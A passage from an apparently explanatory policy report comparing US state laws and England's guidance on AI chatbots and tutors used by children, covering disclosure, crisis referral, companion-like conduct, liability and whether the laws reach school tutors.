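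In Idaho, only the attorney general can seek penalties. These are $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000, or actual damages if those are greater. A model developer is not liable when another company's chatbot breaks the law. England's guidance likewise holds the supplier responsible.

### AI in therapy

Illinois and Nevada passed laws in 2025 to keep AI from replacing therapists. The Illinois law, *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since August 1, 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They can use AI for notes and scheduling but remain responsible for everything it produces. They may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients or "detect emotions or mental states." After a hearing, the state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

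The Illinois law exempts educational resources that are available to the public and do not purport to be therapy. An algebra tutor available only through a school might not qualify, but it hardly needs the exemption because it doesn't offer therapy. The law's ban on detecting emotions could matter more, because a school social worker who holds one of the listed licenses might violate it by using a distress detector like the one England wants, at least while counseling students.

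Nevada's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) addresses schools directly. In force since July 1, 2025, it bars public schools from using AI to perform the mental health duties of counselors, psychologists or social workers. It also requires the state education department to write a policy on how those staff may use AI. An AI tutor probably complies if it detects distress and refers the student to a counselor, but it may not if it spends half an hour talking the student through a panic attack.

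Nevada also prohibits companies from offering AI programmed to provide therapy or implying that their AI is a therapist. Companies that do either risk a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation. The section on schools has no penalty of its own.

### Congress

Congress had not passed a comparable law by mid-November 2026. In June, the House approved a package on children's online safety by 267 to 117, but left out the duty of care that senators wanted (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). On August 5, the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously advanced its own package, which would require AI companies to add privacy safeguards and "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's use of chatbots (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). These measures deal more with privacy and parental control than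 with what a chatbot may say.

In November, senators hoped to use the annual defense bill to pass a measure that would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). The measure would not set rules for how a chatbot talks to a child. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again.

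### The five points

| Instrument and status | Disclosing that it is an AI | Crisis response | Human-like or relationship-building conduct | Who bears the duty | Who can fine or sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England's standards; guidance, January 2026 | Impersonal wording | Support pages; alerts to the safeguarding lead | Avoid "I," names, avatars and closeness | Supplier | Nobody, under the standards themselves |
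| Florida's rule; regulation, policies due by July 1, 2027 | Tools must be "transparent" | None | No tools designed to simulate friendship | School boards | The state can withhold money from districts |
| California SB 243; law, in force since January 2026 | If users could be misled; always for known minors | Referral to a crisis service | Little, apart from sexual content | Operator | Injured people can sue |
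| California SB 1119; law, main duties from July 2027 | Repeated notices to children | Referral, then a parent or direct access to a crisis line | No claims of emotion, romance, encouraged reliance or excessive flattery | Operator | Prosecutors; harmed children and their parents |
| Idaho S 1297; law, from July 2027 | If users could be misled; always for known minors | Referral to a crisis service | No claims of sentience, simulated dependence or romance | Operator | Attorney general |
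| Illinois therapy law; in force since August 2025 | Written notice and consent if AI is used on recorded sessions | None | AI may not conduct therapeutic communication | Licensed professionals and anyone offering therapy | State department |
| Nevada AB 406; law, in force since July 2025 | None, but AI may not pose as a therapist | None | No AI programmed to act as a therapist | AI companies, public schools and clinicians | State health officials, but not over the schools section |

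The clauses on disclosure and crises recur almost word for word. California's disclosure clause applies when a person would be "misled to believe that the person is interacting with a human," and Idaho's when people would be "misled to believe that they are interacting with a human." Both laws also give a suicide hotline and a crisis text line as examples of where to refer users, and both set a three-hour interval for reminding minors that they are talking to an AI.

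The school rules resemble these laws more in ideas than in wording. England's guidance, Utah's bill, Idaho's law and SB 1119 all address emotional dependence, but in different words. England and California both object to flattery.

Only the education texts recommend that a chatbot withhold an answer, give hints first, or tell a teacher how much of the work it did. None of the texts that recommend this is binding, so a companion chatbot or a school's tutor could do all of a child's homework and still comply with every law in the table. The rule with the best evidence behind it has less legal force than the rules on friendship and flattery.

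There is no evidence so far that a regulator outside education has borrowed from a school mandate. California could have borrowed from England, which published its clause on flattery eight months before California enacted one. But *A Victory for Children*, the sponsors' press release from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, credits two California bills from 2025, SB 243 and AB 1064, and mentions no school rule. It traces the list of prohibited conduct, including flattery, to AB 1064, which is older than the English clause. California and England more likely wrote similar rules because they were worried about the same chatbots.

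### Do these laws cover a school's tutor?

California's chatbot legislation might also cover AI tutors in K–12 schools. SB 1119 exempts colleges that provide a chatbot only for educational use, and employers that provide one only to staff. It has no such exemption for K–12 schools, and neither does SB 243.

Both laws define a companion chatbot partly as one that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs." Florida's rule depends on intent, but California's definition depends on what the chatbot can do. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists mentoring, which is close to tutoring, among the social needs that some companion chatbots serve. A supplier that followed England's standards could argue that its tutor is not a companion, because the tutor would have no name, would not call itself "I" and would avoid personal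 conversation. That argument would be harder to make for a tutor that has a human name and asks about the student's dog.

If SB 1119 does cover Max, some of its protections will fit a classroom badly. In a 90-minute class, Max would have to stop after an hour by default, and only a parent, not the teacher, could extend the session. The law also turns off memory of earlier conversations by default, though a tutor needs to know what the student learned last week. An exception for user preferences, "including, but not limited to, educational settings," might allow Max to keep that memory, but the wording is unclear.

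A district could itself be an operator, since the law applies to any "person" who makes a companion chatbot available to users in the state. A court might decide that "person" excludes public bodies, but the law's exemption for colleges, many of which are public, suggests that it includes them.

The overlap would also help families. They could sue the supplier, which Florida's rule does not provide for. The supplier would also have to reassess the risks before releasing a substantially modified version, so it could not quietly switch to a model that behaves very differently. Independent audits start by 2029 and repeat every two years, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. That exemption will probably cover most companies that sell only tutoring software.

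California's school rules and chatbot law overlap. Idaho's chatbot law, S 1297, probably doesn't apply to a tutor that only a district's students can open, because the tutor isn't accessible to the general public. The law also excludes chatbots that deal with a "narrow and discrete topic," which might describe an algebra tutor. Another exclusion, for chatbots available only to people with a commercial agreement, doesn't quite fit students because they don't sign the contract with the supplier.

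From July 2027, chatbots on Idaho students' phones will need a suicide protocol. Idaho's law on AI in schools, S 1227, does not itself require one, so the AI tutor on a school laptop may not need it.

### What schools have that other settings lack

School rules can require more than these laws partly because schools have four advantages. The first is that an institution buys the tutor and can test it, negotiate the contract or refuse to buy, whereas a parent who downloads an app can only accept the terms or delete it.

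Schools also know who their students are. Each account is tied to one student and their grade, so a tutor doesn't have to guess whether it is talking to a child or an adult. The school knows whom to call if the child is in danger.

A responsible adult is nearby during the school day, but that is much less certain when a student logs in from home at 11 p.m. Schools, parents and students broadly agree that the tutor should help the student learn, though they disagree about what to teach and how.

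The table shows which of these advantages exist elsewhere. The banking row is based on how banks generally work, not on a particular law.

| Setting | Institution that buys | Known users | Responsible adult nearby | Agreed aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School | Yes | Yes | Yes in class, often not at home | Mostly |
| Health care, in a clinic | Yes | Yes | Yes, a clinician | Mostly |
| Banking | Yes, for its own benefit | Yes | No, though staff may be a phone call away | Partly |
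| Consumer chatbot | No | Sometimes | No | No |

A clinic is the setting most like a school. It knows its patients, a clinician is responsible for their care, and everyone wants the patient to get better. A health regulator could therefore plausibly require an AI system to alert a clinician to signs of danger, as England wants AI tutors to alert the safeguarding lead. A mental health app downloaded at home has almost none of these advantages, so Illinois and Nevada restricted what such apps can offer.

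A bank buys or builds its chatbot and checks its customers' identities, but it also wants to sell them products. A customer who asks about paying off a credit card wants to do it as cheaply as possible, while the bank earns more if the debt lasts. Before writing rules about good advice, a regulator would have to decide whose interests the chatbot should serve. California's and Idaho's companion chatbot laws won't help much, because both exempt chatbots that companies use only for customer service.

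SB 1119 tries to replace three of these advantages in consumer chatbots. Operators can get a user's age bracket from the device's operating system or app store, a parent can link an account to the child's, and an outside auditor does some of the checking that a school district might do before buying. These substitutes are weaker than what schools have. For example, a linked parent may be asleep or at work.

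Laws for consumer chatbots cannot set one agreed aim for every conversation. Somebody who asks a chatbot to solve 3*x* + 7 = 22 may be a student avoiding homework or a parent checking it. The student should probably get a hint first, but the parent just needs the answer.
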